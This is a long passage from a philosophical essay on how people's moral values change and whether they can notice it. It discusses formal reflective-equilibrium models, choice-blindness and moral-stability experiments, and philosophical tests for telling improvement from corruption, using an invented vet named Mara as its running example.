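The numbers in this example are invented. The pool contains seven sentences. Two are principles: "Pain matters whoever feels it" (the universal principle) and "Pain matters if and only if a human being feels it" (the human principle). The other five each apply to one case: a baby's pain matters, and likewise a dog's, a cat's, a rabbit's and a fish's. The weights are 0.55 for account, 0.35 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness.

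Last month, Mara accepted the sentences about the baby, dog, cat and rabbit but had no view about fish. The universal principle fits these judgements best, with a score of 0.991. Once she adopts it, she also accepts its implications, including that a fish's pain matters.

Now suppose an alteration reverses only her judgement about dogs, a narrower change than the one in her story. The universal principle contradicts this judgement, for a penalty of 1. It also has three consequences on which she has no view: the principle itself, the denial of the human principle, and the sentence about fish. These add 0.9 to the penalty. Account is therefore 1 − (1.9/7)², or 0.926, and the principle's score is 0.55 × 0.926 + 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.959. The human principle scores only 0.906 because it contradicts her judgements about cats and rabbits. Theories with several narrow principles can fit her judgements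 more closely, but they lose too much systematicity to score above 0.92.

She adopts the universal principle and then reconsiders her commitments. Taking back her judgement about dogs would lower faithfulness by 1/49, while keeping it would lower account by the same amount. Account has the larger weight, so she takes the judgement back. She is back to her old view of dogs and has learned something about fish.

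With different weights, she would not return. If faithfulness counts for 0.40 and the other two measures for 0.30 each, she still adopts the universal principle, but she scores higher by continuing to judge that the dog's pain doesn't matter. She stops there, but she isn't in reflective equilibrium because her principle contradicts her judgement.

How many judgements the alteration reverses also makes a difference. With the original weights, the results are as follows.

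| Judgements reversed | Score of universal principle | Score of human principle | Animals whose pain matters, after reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.829 | All four |
| Dog | 0.959 | 0.906 | All four |
| Dog and cat | 0.906 | 0.959 | None |
| Dog, cat and rabbit | 0.829 | 0.991 | None |

In the third case, Mara still cares about rabbits when she begins to reflect, but stops caring as a result of reflecting. Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, argue that people should assess distorted commitments during reflection rather than try to filter them out beforehand. This works well when only the judgement about dogs is distorted, but when most of the relevant judgements are distorted, the sound one looks mistaken.

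In the last case, Mara's commitments have been thoroughly altered, and no choice of weights gives her a reason to return to her earlier ones. The human principle fits everything she now thinks, and faithfulness favors keeping her altered commitments because she starts with them. Beisbart and colleagues prove more generally that any combination with the highest possible score is the end point of some process of reflection, because an agent could have started with the commitments it contains.

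We could instead measure faithfulness against Mara's commitments from last month. Her old outlook with fish added would then score highest. But if she started from her present judgements, kept the original weights, and adjusted her theory and her commitments one at a time, she would still adopt the human principle and stay with it. She would have to change both at once to get back to her old outlook.

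The result also depends on which sentences are in the pool. If someone added "Pain matters unless a dog feels it", this single principle would fit the isolated alteration perfectly, and Mara would have nothing to correct. Beisbart and colleagues count principles regardless of their complexity, and suggest keeping complicated ones out of the pool. That is sensible, but it means whoever sets up the pool has already decided that an exception for dogs is an unwelcome complication. The human principle also contains an exception, since it excludes all other animals, and Mara would regard it as perfectly natural.

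### What larger simulations found

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to test the complaint that reflection doesn't bring people's views closer together. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical relations among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only full equilibria, arguing that critics can't blame the method for results that fall short of its own standard.

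Of the starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium. About 77% of these led to exactly one, and the others could lead to several, depending on how the agent broke ties. So even a single agent with fixed commitments and weights may be able to reach different equilibria. Freivogel then looked at the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one equilibrium, and in 27% of them both agents reached the same one.

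Partial agreement was more common. The share of pairs whose commitments could be combined without contradiction rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. The average similarity between two agents' commitments rose from 0.46 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many random starting points contradict themselves and so automatically count as incompatible with everything else, which means some pairs became compatible partly because each agent had removed contradictions from her own views.

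In a second experiment, Freivogel took 30 sets of logical relations and tried all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different equilibria. He concludes that the method doesn't allow "anything goes". That is right about whole outlooks, but in all 30 sets, every sentence was accepted in some equilibrium and rejected in another, so no value was accepted from every starting point. Freivogel replies that people who discovered such differences would have grounds to reconsider, which the agents in the model can't do.

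Brandt and other critics have complained that the method is too conservative, and *Is Reflective Equilibrium Overly Conservative?* (Freivogel 2024) is devoted to this charge. Beisbart and colleagues answer that how conservative the method is depends on the weights. Freivogel's 2023 results fit this answer. When he raised the weight of faithfulness to 0.44, only 15% of pairs reached the same equilibrium, though average similarity hardly changed. He had also cut systematicity to 0.10, which may be partly responsible. When he raised systematicity to 0.55 and kept faithfulness at 0.10, the share rose to 34%, because agents who insist on simple theories have fewer equilibria they can reach.

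Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion with a different model. Their agents consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments, rather than seeing the whole topic at once. Each case is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. A principle consists of a central case and a tolerance, which is how much another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the principle. Agents have intuitions about whether to accept or reject some of the cases. When an intuition conflicts with an agent's principle, the agent can suppress the intuition, postpone the case, or change the principle's central case or tolerance.

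The simulations had ten agents that never communicated. When the agents started with different principles, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. When they started with the same principle, they still tended to drift apart, and they drifted further the more intuitions they had, because every conflict gave them another choice. They stayed close together only when they also considered the cases in the same order, agreed on which features were most important, had equally many intuitions and handled conflicts in similar ways. Clustering their intuitions around one key feature helped only if they had few intuitions.

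The two sets of results don't really conflict. Freivogel started his agents far apart and measured partial agreement, so agreement had plenty of room to increase. Baumgaertner and Lassiter counted identical end points, and agents who start with the same principle can only stay together or separate. Their agents also never reopen a case once they have classified it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose this rule so that every agent would reach an equilibrium, but it probably adds to the divergence by making early choices permanent. It would be a bad rule for Mara, because she could never reconsider what she decided on her first morning.

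Neither study can show how often *people* would converge. Freivogel's sentences have no content, and real people don't start from random commitments. They share a human temperament and much of their upbringing, which might bring them closer together than the simulated agents. They also talk to each other, and Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who did so would agree far more often, though people who talk can also converge on errors. But real topics involve far more than seven sentences, which gives people more opportunities to diverge. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, compared four versions of the first model and found that its behaviour depended so much on the set-up that they could draw no general conclusions about its performance. The simulations do show that two careful agents can each follow a reasonable version of the method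 correctly and still reach different conclusions.

### Random walks and free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill expect divergence for reasons that don't depend on a computer model. They compare reflection to walking. Two people who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because they haven't reflected enough to diverge. Much of this agreement also concerns things like health and wealth, which are useful whatever a person ultimately cares about.

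The comparison assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If good arguments push everyone the same way, reflection is more like rain running down into valleys. Freivogel's second experiment, in which hundreds of starting points led to about twenty destinations, seems closer to this picture, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents behave more like the walkers. If there are valleys, what matters for Mara is whether the alteration moved her into a different one. In the illustration, reversing one judgement did not do so, but reversing two did.

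In Forethought's essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill add that reflection leaves many questions open, which they call "free parameters". Some of these concern values. Two people who both became utilitarians and thought that only pleasure matters would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which of countless possible experiences are best, and what kinds of brain could produce them. If there is no independent fact about which experiences are best, it is hard to see why they would give the same answers. Shared human preferences would be little help, because nobody has had most of the possible experiences.

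Other free parameters concern the procedure, such as how much intuitions should count against the simplicity of a theory and how far a person is willing to move from where she started. The formal model represents choices like these as numerical weights, and changing the weights was enough to change whether Mara took back her judgement about dogs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think advanced AI could remove many factual errors and let people explore a vast number of possible reflections, but they don't expect this to make people converge if they start with different values or prefer different ways of reflecting.

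These considerations count against convergence mainly if an anti-realist view such as idealising subjectivism is true. Moorhouse and MacAskill think convergence is more likely if realism is true, because there would then be moral truths for people to discover. But people might not be motivated by what they discover. If moral truth doesn't depend on what people want, it may be very different from what they want and seem alien to them.

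Whether a person could accept such a truth and remain unmoved depends on how moral judgement relates to motivation. Externalists think that she could sincerely judge an act wrong and be no less inclined to do it. Internalists think that anyone who makes the judgement is at least somewhat motivated by it. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that internalism has a drawback too, because it gives people who suspect that a moral truth would be inconvenient a reason not to learn it, like someone who avoids a lecture on giving to charity. If the externalists are right, reflection might restore Mara's belief that the dog's pain matters without getting her out of bed. If the internalists are right, the belief would give her some motivation to get up, but she has slept well since her change and may prefer not to start thinking about the dog.

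## Whether people notice that their values have changed

Mara will think about the dog only if something prompts her to. Learning that she used to see its pain differently might do so. Whether people notice such changes in themselves is an empirical question, separate from which values are right, because people can notice or miss a change whether it is for the better or for the worse. No psychologist could ethically do to anyone what happened to Mara, so the evidence comes from smaller, more ordinary changes.

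### Reversed answers on a clipboard

In studies of "choice blindness", psychologists at Lund University in Sweden let a person choose something, secretly swap the outcome, and see whether the person notices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used this method on moral opinions in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*. They asked 160 people in a park to rate from 1 to 9 how much they agreed with 12 statements. About half rated general principles, such as whether promoting citizens' welfare matters more than protecting their personal integrity. The others rated positions on current controversies, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email on a large scale to combat crime and terrorism.

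The experimenters then secretly reversed the meaning of some of the statements. The originals were on a lightly glued slip of paper, which stuck to the back of the clipboard when the participant turned the page, revealing the reversed versions underneath. Someone who had strongly agreed that governments should *not* monitor email now seemed to have strongly agreed that they should. Each participant read out and explained three answers, two of which had been reversed.

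Participants immediately noticed about a third of the reversed principles and about half of the reversed opinions on current issues. A few more said afterwards that they had felt something was wrong. Even counting these later reports, participants missed 56% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed opinions, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Those who noticed a reversal usually assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale.

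Many participants also defended the views they had just rejected. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers, and agreed that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. People with extreme opinions were more likely to notice a reversal, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their original answers were at the very ends of the scale. People who said they generally held strong moral opinions were no more likely than others to notice.

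Some participants may have noticed a reversal and kept quiet out of embarrassment. Hall and colleagues tried to prevent this by making answers easy to correct and by asking about suspicions several times afterwards, and they report that people who had missed a reversal seemed genuinely surprised. A more important limit is that the experiment falsified the record of participants' opinions, while the opinions themselves presumably stayed the same. Mara's values have changed, and her records are accurate. In both cases, though, the person's values don't match the record, and the experiment suggests that people can easily miss such a mismatch. Hall and colleagues also point out that if people could reliably feel what their moral views were, arguing for the opposite view should have felt wrong.

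People may sense that something is wrong with an answer without noticing that it has been changed. In an Argentine study, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, participants were less confident about reversed answers even when they didn't detect the reversal. The study found no effect on how people intended to vote, unlike an earlier experiment during a Swedish general election. Voters in the Swedish experiment detected no more than 22% of the altered answers (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013, *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*).

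### Whether the false opinions last

Participants might have been just making conversation, without changing their opinions. To test this, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked people about the same issues again a week later. They ran the experiment twice, with 140 people and then with another 232, whose average age was about 23. Participants used a tablet to rate 12 political proposals, such as putting the Swedish state back in charge of schools. The tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the opposite side of the scale. In both experiments, participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own.

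Participants rated the proposals again a few minutes later. On the questions where they had accepted a reversal, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side from their original ones. A week later, the figure was 41%, compared with 12% for questions that the experimenters had left alone. In the second experiment, the figure was 67% after a few minutes and 47% after a week, compared with 17% for the questions left alone.

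These percentages probably exaggerate the effect. Participants had been less confident about the answers whose reversal they accepted, so they might have drifted on those questions anyway. A fairer measure includes all the reversed answers, noticed or not, because the tablet had picked them at random. After a week, these had moved towards the false answer by about 5 points more than the untouched ones in the first experiment and about 7 points more in the second, on a scale of 100. The shift was modest, but it came from a single false report of what the person had said.

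Half the participants only had to confirm each answer, while the rest also had to explain it. Among those who accepted a reversal, the views of participants who gave reasons shifted about 50% more immediately afterwards and nearly twice as much after a week. Giving reasons is a large part of reflection, so this should worry anyone who relies on reflection. People can evidently produce arguments for a position they never took, and then come to hold it partly because they argued for it. After her thorough alteration, Mara has an argument that only human suffering matters, and she may mistakenly think it led her to that view.

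Strandberg and colleagues found that participants who did well on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer noticed more of the reversals, but those who were more involved in politics did not. The experiments do not show whether the effect lasts longer than a week, or whether it extends from opinions about schools to what people care about most. Other results are mixed. In Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, participants chose between faces, and according to Strandberg and colleagues, their preferences shifted at first but the effect was absent a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback could make people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but claims this only for the moment of the experiment.

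### The same dilemmas a week apart

Values might also change without any trickery. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments*, asked 288 people, nearly all British, about six dilemmas in which an agent could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the agent should do it. Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas again, with the agents' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognise.

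In a blog post about the study, also called *How stable are moral judgments* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong report that 49% of the ratings changed at least a little. On average, 14% were revisions, meaning that a participant judged on one occasion that the agent should act, or should not act, but did not make the same judgment on the other. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that they varied exactly together.

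Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited the same people back a third time to test the obvious explanation, that some had thought again and found better reasons. They found no evidence for it or for two other explanations they considered. They allow that some of the instability may be measurement error, since a person who hesitates between 5 and 6 may tick either. The instability is not limited to dilemmas about killing. In an earlier thesis, *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren found that people's answers to two general questionnaires about morality were about as stable.

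None of this shows that people failed to notice a change, because the researchers didn't show them their earlier answers. It does suggest that people often give different answers without having a reason they could report. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, by Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, points out that researchers typically survey each person's moral preferences only once, which is reasonable only if the answers are stable. Similarly, if Mara finds one entry in an old diary in which she judged a case differently, the difference may be only ordinary variation from one week to the next.

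### Philosophers who had made up their minds

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers judge moral cases differently depending on the order in which they consider them. Philosophers spend years examining moral judgements, so they might be expected to know which of their own are firm. After finding order effects in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman ran a second study to see whether expertise or reflection would reduce them. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* compared 497 people who had graduate degrees in philosophy with 921 other academics.

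Every participant judged two cases in which a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, someone can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the other case, someone can stop it by pushing a man in front of it or, in some versions, dropping him through a trapdoor. Participants rated each act from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). On average, they rated diverting the boxcar as mildly good (3.2) when Switch came first and slightly bad (4.2) when it came second.

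The order of the cases affected the philosophers as much as the other academics. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% rated the two cases equally when Switch came first, and 56% did so when it came second. The effect was no smaller among philosophers who reported that they already had a stable opinion about such cases.

Reflection didn't help either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half the participants to consider arguments on both sides and imagine how they would respond to other versions of the case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. A change in wording also had a large effect. Philosophers chose between a plan that would certainly save some of the people threatened by a disaster and a gamble that might save all or none of them. When the options described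 how many people would die, 79% chose the gamble, but only 32% did so when equivalent options described how many would be saved.

A minute or two of thought is a poor substitute for wide reflective equilibrium, and a defender of that method could say that people overcome such effects by comparing many cases. The results offer some support for this. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases influenced whether philosophers endorsed the general principle that it is worse to kill someone as a means than as a side effect, but the second study did not reproduce that result, so philosophers' principles may be steadier than their judgements about cases. However, in simulations by Baumgaertner and Lassiter, agents drifted apart when they considered the cases in different orders.

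The experiments also compared different people who saw the cases in different orders. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that to estimate accurately how far framing affects moral judgements, researchers also need to present the different versions to the same people. A difference in averages could come from many people shifting a little or from a few shifting a lot. A philosopher who reported a stable opinion might reasonably hope that she was one of those who didn't shift at all, but she would need better evidence than her own sense that her opinion was stable.

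### Predicting one's own values

People may also misjudge how much their values will change in the future. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as success and security. Some participants then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years. To see whether people underestimated future change, the researchers compared, for example, 30-year-olds' predictions with 40-year-olds' reports about the same decade of life.

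Quoidbach and colleagues found that, at every age, people predicted less change in their values than people ten years older reported. The gap was smaller among older people but remained among those over 50. The same pattern held for personality and for preferences such as a favourite kind of music. The researchers concluded that people tend to think they have now become the person they will remain.

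Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, objected that the study relied on people's memories instead of measuring how much they changed. The 30-year-olds may have been right about the future, and the 40-year-olds may have exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and colleagues had already addressed this for personality by using another survey, which tested 3,808 people twice, about ten years apart. On a measure where a lower number means more change, those people scored 0.52, compared with 0.51 for participants who looked back on the past decade and 0.65 for those who looked ahead. This suggests that people predicted too little change, although the two surveys used different questionnaires and different people. The researchers had no such check for values.

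The science writer David Berreby reports a subtler objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg. Someone can be sure that she will change without being able to predict how. If she is equally likely to care more or less about success in ten years, her present rating may be the most sensible prediction. If she answers this way for all ten values, she will seem to expect no change at all. In another study, Quoidbach and colleagues avoided this problem by asking 1,163 people how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". The pattern was the same, but the question wasn't specifically about values.

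The study therefore gives only moderate support to the claim that people underestimate how much their values will change. People also readily reported that they had changed over the past ten years, and their reports of how much their personality had changed were about right on average. But a person may know roughly how much she has changed and still be wrong about what she used to care about.

### Records as checks on past values

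What someone used to value is an ordinary matter of fact, and the old objection does not account for this. Premise (2) therefore applies to Mara's beliefs about her past values just as it applies to her beliefs about the dose. If she believes that she never cared about animals, she is mistaken, and there is evidence that could show her that.

Diaries and witnesses can be used to establish that Mara used to care about dogs, whatever one thinks about metaethics. Even an error theorist can accept this claim, because it is about Mara's psychology. A realist needs the same evidence to establish it, and believing in moral facts doesn't help her interpret that evidence.

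Memory alone is not a very good check. Strandberg and colleagues cite research by Wolfe and Williams which found that when people's beliefs change, they remember their earlier beliefs as closer to their current ones than they were. If Mara's values were thoroughly altered, she might sincerely tell a colleague that she had always thought animals' pain unimportant and had only pretended otherwise for the owners' sake. Written records are useful because they don't change when a person's beliefs do.

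Suppose she goes through her case notes (the numbers here are invented). In the month before the change, she treated 40 dogs in severe pain and gave painkillers to 38. In the month since, she has treated 41 and given painkillers to 17, each time because the owner asked. She first looks for explanations that don't involve her values. The practice has not run short of the drugs, and no new guidance has come out. Her pain scores for the dogs still agree with her colleague's, so she has not become worse at recognising pain. Her beliefs about the dogs' suffering seem unchanged, but she no longer acts on them in the same way.

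The notes don't yet rule out her claim that she was only trying to please the owners. To test it, she needs to know what she did when there was no owner to please. The diary describes a night she spent with an injured stray, and her bank statements show that she paid for its operation herself. Her colleague remembers her crying when the stray died. Even by Harman's standard, this is evidence of her former concern, because the concern helps explain what she did and wrote.

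Any of these sources could mislead Mara. People flatter themselves in diaries, and a colleague who dislikes how she has changed may exaggerate her former virtues. The choice-blindness experiments show that people can accept a false record of their views and then defend it. But the wholesaler's invoices, the bank statements and the colleague's memory are unlikely to all be wrong in the same way. A consistent difference across dozens of cases is also much better evidence than a single diary entry, because ordinary variation is unlikely to explain it.

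The experiments also suggest that if Mara wants to compare her present values with her past ones, she should write down her present answers before she looks at the old ones. Otherwise, she may adopt whatever she reads, or persuade herself that she has thought so all along. It would be better still if she had kept such a list before the change. People who expect their values to stay the same have little reason to make one, which is perhaps the most harmful effect of the end-of-history illusion.

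She can still do all of this despite her new indifference, because counting prescriptions doesn't require caring about dogs. But she needs a reason to look, and after a thorough change in her values, her own feelings wouldn't give her one. Her colleague could give her one by asking why she has stopped giving painkillers.

Once Mara accepts that her values have changed, she still has to decide what to do about it, and her records don't contain the answer. Imagine another vet, Tom, who used to dock puppies' tails without an anaesthetic and now finds the practice horrible. His old notes would show as clear a change as Mara's, but few people would advise him to return to his old values. Mara may also learn from her notes when the change happened, and perhaps that she had read nothing new and met no unusual case that week. But she can't learn from them whether a value that arrived in this way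 deserves less trust.

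## Telling improvement from corruption

Suppose Mara's records show that she stopped caring about animals one night, for no reason she can find. Before that night she would have wanted the change undone, but now she would leave it alone.

Carlsmith describes two cases in which a person can see such a change coming. In one, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert her too. The book looks to her like a tool for brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a better way to live. In the other, which Carl Shulman suggested to him, people who spend time in a bliss-inducing machine come to regard being in it as the highest good. The machine gives their brains a very strong reward, but of the same kind as travel, good food or falling in love. Someone who now values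 other things above pleasure might see the users as contented addicts, or she might suspect that they know something she doesn't.

The altruist can be certain that the novel would convince her and still wonder whether it should. Philosophers have proposed several tests for such cases that don't seem to require knowing which values are right. The tests depend on how the change came about, or on what the earlier or later self thinks of it.

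### Whether the influence could have produced any value

If a speaker could have persuaded his audience of the opposite just as easily, they have learned only how skilful he is. The same test applies to influences on values. In the choice-blindness experiments, many participants defended whichever answer appeared on the clipboard, so there is good reason to distrust the opinions they came away with. Mara's change probably fails this test too, since whatever removed her concern for animals overnight could presumably have removed her concern for children.

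Carlsmith points out that ordinary attachments also do badly on this test. A woman who loves her home town would have loved a different one if she had grown up there, and few people think she should love hers less for that reason. The test also misses influences that depend on their content. The novel may work only because of its message about egoism, so that an equally well-written novel in praise of thrift would convert nobody. The novel about egoism would then pass the test, even if it exploited a weakness that nearly everyone shares.

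Realists can easily explain why the test matters. A process that could have produced any value is no evidence of which values are right, just as a stopped watch is no evidence of the time. Anti-realists who think there is nothing for values to track need another explanation. They could say that such a process puts a person's values under someone else's control, but what happened to Mara could have happened without anyone controlling it.

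### Asking the earlier self or the later one

Another test is whether the earlier self would have consented. The altruist would refuse to read the novel, and the old Mara would have refused her change, so both changes fail this test.

At least one improvement also fails the test of whether the earlier self would have consented to the change. Tom, the vet who came to find tail-docking horrible, had always known that it hurt. Suppose he changed his mind after reading another vet's memoir about her work with puppies. If someone had told him beforehand how the book would change him, he would have declined to read it because he didn't want to become sentimental. People also consent to changes that harm them, as a curious person might when she tries the bliss machine for an afternoon. Giving people full information about the outcome beforehand doesn't obviously help, because they would still judge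 it by their existing values. The test doesn't assume realism, but it treats the earlier values as the standard merely because they came first.

Harry Frankfurt's work on free will suggests asking the later self instead. In a 1971 paper, he distinguished a person's desires from her desires about which of them should move her to act. An unwilling addict wants a drug but wishes that this desire did not move him, while a willing addict is glad that it does. Frankfurt later held that a desire is a person's own if she identifies with it, however she acquired it. By this standard, the desire of the machine's users for more bliss is fully their own, and so is the thoroughly altered Mara's indifference. But brainwashing can produce approval along with the new value, so approval is weak evidence that the change was an improvement.

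Someone can also fail to endorse a change for the better. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn grows fond of Jim, who is escaping from slavery, and can't bring himself to turn him in. Huck believes he is doing wrong and concludes that he must be wicked. Jonathan Bennett used the case to argue that a person's sympathies can be better than his principles. None of this refutes Frankfurt, who was explaining when a desire belongs to a person, not when she is better for having it. But it makes his account a poor test of improvement, although it has the advantage of not needing moral facts.

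### How the value arose

Alfred Mele, in *Autonomous Agents* (1995), thinks that whether a person holds a value autonomously depends partly on how the person acquired it. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works very hard because she has gradually come to value philosophy above almost everything else. Beth is just as talented but has other interests. Their dean wants Beth to publish more, so he hires brainwashers to secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now approves of her values as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele holds that only Ann has them autonomously, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life and left her practically unable to shed the new values.

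This gives the expected answer about Mara, but if a stroke had given Tom his horror of docking, it would have bypassed his capacities completely, and he would still have stopped hurting puppies. The novel raises the opposite problem. It would work through the altruist's capacities, since she would read it, think about it and find it convincing.

John Christman proposed in 1991 that a value is autonomous if the person did not resist its development, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it, provided that her reflection was minimally rational and unimpaired. The old Mara would have resisted. In later work, he asked instead whether the person would feel alienated from the value after reflecting on how she acquired it. The thoroughly altered Mara could read through her case notes and feel only relief, so her new values would count as autonomous under the later test but not the earlier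 one.

Neither Mele nor Christman relies on realism, and neither denies that people can autonomously become worse. A realist who treats a value's bad history as evidence against it would have to show that people's own capacities tend to lead them towards moral truth, which Hayward doubts. A constructivist can more easily say that a value is more likely to fit a person's other values if the person reasoned their way to it.

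| Change | Could the influence have produced only certain values? | Would the earlier self have consented? | Does the later self endorse it? | Did it work through the person's own capacities? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The altruist reads the novel | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses the bliss machine | Unclear | Sometimes | Yes | Unclear |
| Mara's thorough alteration | No | No | Yes | No |
| Tom reads the memoir | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

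All these tests give the same results for the novel and the memoir. Someone who thinks that Tom improved but that the altruist would not can't be relying on the tests, even in combination. She might suspect that the novel uses a trick that the memoir doesn't, and she may be right. But if her only evidence is that readers become egoists, she is judging the process by its result. A realist can say that Tom discovered a moral truth. Lenman, who thought that the bully Ian improved because he came to attend to the right things, could say much the same about Tom. Both answers depend on a moral judgement about puppies and people.

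The tests are still useful for deciding what to reconsider. Mara's change fails three of them, so she has good reason to reconsider whether dogs' pain matters.

### Deciding on behalf of several selves

L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people sometimes can't choose by working out how much they would value each outcome. In her best-known example, someone has a single chance to become a vampire. All her friends recommend it, but they have already become vampires, and they tell her no human can understand what it is like. She can't know what being a vampire is like until she becomes one, and becoming one would also change what she cares about. Paul thinks having a first child can be like this.

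She suggests that people can base the choice on whether they want to discover what the new life and the new preferences would be like. Some people may decide to become parents this way. The suggestion is less helpful for telling improvement from corruption, since a curious altruist could read the novel for the same reason.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposes that a person should take a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose, as an invented example, that Mara could take a drug that would restore her old concern. Each self rates the two lives from 0 to 10, and the future self is the one who would exist after the choice in question.

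| Self | Rating of restoring the concern | Rating of staying indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| Past | 10 | 0 |
| Present | 2 | 6 |
| Future | 10 | 7 |

If the past self has a weight of 0.2, the present self 0.5 and the future self 0.3, restoring the concern scores 6.0 and staying indifferent scores 5.1, so she should take the drug. If she moves 0.1 from her past self to her present self, restoring the concern scores 5.2 and staying indifferent scores 5.7, so she should refuse it. Pettigrew gives people considerable freedom to choose the weights.

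His proposal gives no single self complete authority and doesn't assume realism. However, it treats a corrupted self's values the same way as an improved self's. Anything that makes a future self extremely enthusiastic can also distort the result. If the machine's users rated their lives at 1,000 on the same scale, giving that future self even a small weight would be enough to favor entering the machine for almost anyone. To prevent this, Pettigrew needs a way to compare the strength of different selves' values, which is hard when they have little in common.

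### When refining one's values pays

Some changes of value don't set one self against another, such as when an agent works out more precisely what she already cares about. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, she can expect to do better if she refines her values in this way before she acts.

In their model, an agent first evaluates her options without looking closely at them. She then examines the option that seems best, A, and distinguishes two ways of doing it that she had not considered separately. She doesn't yet know the utilities u₁ and u₂ she will give them, or the probability q she will give the first way, given that she does A. q must lie strictly between 0 and 1, and the theorem needs two further conditions.

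- *Reflection principle*: the utility she gives A now equals the utility she expects to give it after thinking, so U(A) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂], where E stands for the expected value.
- *Refinement uncertainty*: she thinks there is some chance that u₁ and u₂ will differ.

The larger of two different numbers is greater than any weighted average that gives some weight to both. The agent gets the average if she doesn't refine A, but refining it lets her pick the better version. So E[max(u₁, u₂)] > U(A).

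For example, suppose the old Mara is treating an elderly dog with cancer. She gives a utility of 10 to sending it home with painkillers and 8 to operating. If she sends it home, she could either visit it every day or telephone its owner once a week, and she is currently equally likely to do either. She thinks there is a 50% chance that, on reflection, she would value the visits at 14 and the calls at 6, and a 50% chance that she would value both at 10. The average value of visits and calls is 10 in either case, as the reflection principle requires. But after reflecting she could choose whichever she valued more, which would be worth 14 in the first case and 10 in the second, so her expected utility is 12.

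She gains 2 by reflecting, minus the cost of the effort. London and Mohseni show that if each round of refinement brings a smaller expected gain than the last, she should continue as long as the next round's expected gain is at least its cost. If a second and third round would bring gains of 1 and 0.5, and each round costs 0.8, she should reflect twice and then act.

Refinement can also help when values conflict. After her isolated alteration, Mara is torn at bedtime between a faint wish to relieve a dog's pain and a strong wish for a full night's sleep. If she looks more closely at what treating the dog could involve, she may think of giving it a long-acting painkiller before she closes the surgery. If this serves both wishes better than anything else she could do, she can help the dog without deciding whether her wince or her indifference is the mistake. London and Mohseni prove that reflection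 has some chance of finding such an option if the agent's uncertainty allows for one, though it may fail in any particular case.

By design, the theorem excludes experiences that transform a person's preferences, so it doesn't cover the egoist novel. If we apply it anyway, the reflection principle fails, because the altruist now gives donating to charity a utility of 10, say, but expects to give it 2 after reading. She could notice this mismatch before opening the book. The principle would also have failed for Tom if someone had told him what the memoir would do. A person who trusted a book to improve her judgement, and knew what it would lead her to think, would presumably have begun to think so already. A predictable shift therefore shows that she doesn't trust the process, though her distrust might be mistaken.

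An unpredictable corruption is harder to detect in this way. Suppose a pill would make the old Mara love visits and dislike telephone calls, or the reverse, with equal probability. She would value one at 14 and the other at 6, but she can't tell which. Her present valuation of 10 matches the average she expects, and she knows that the two utilities will differ. Both formal conditions hold, and her expected utility seems to rise from 10 to 14. Yet if she now values both ways of caring for the dog at 10, the pill will get her nothing she now wants. The pill violates the background assumption that her later utilities describe commitments she already has more precisely. To apply the theorem, she must already know that she is refining her values and not just acquiring different ones.

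### Moral learning in conversations with an AI system

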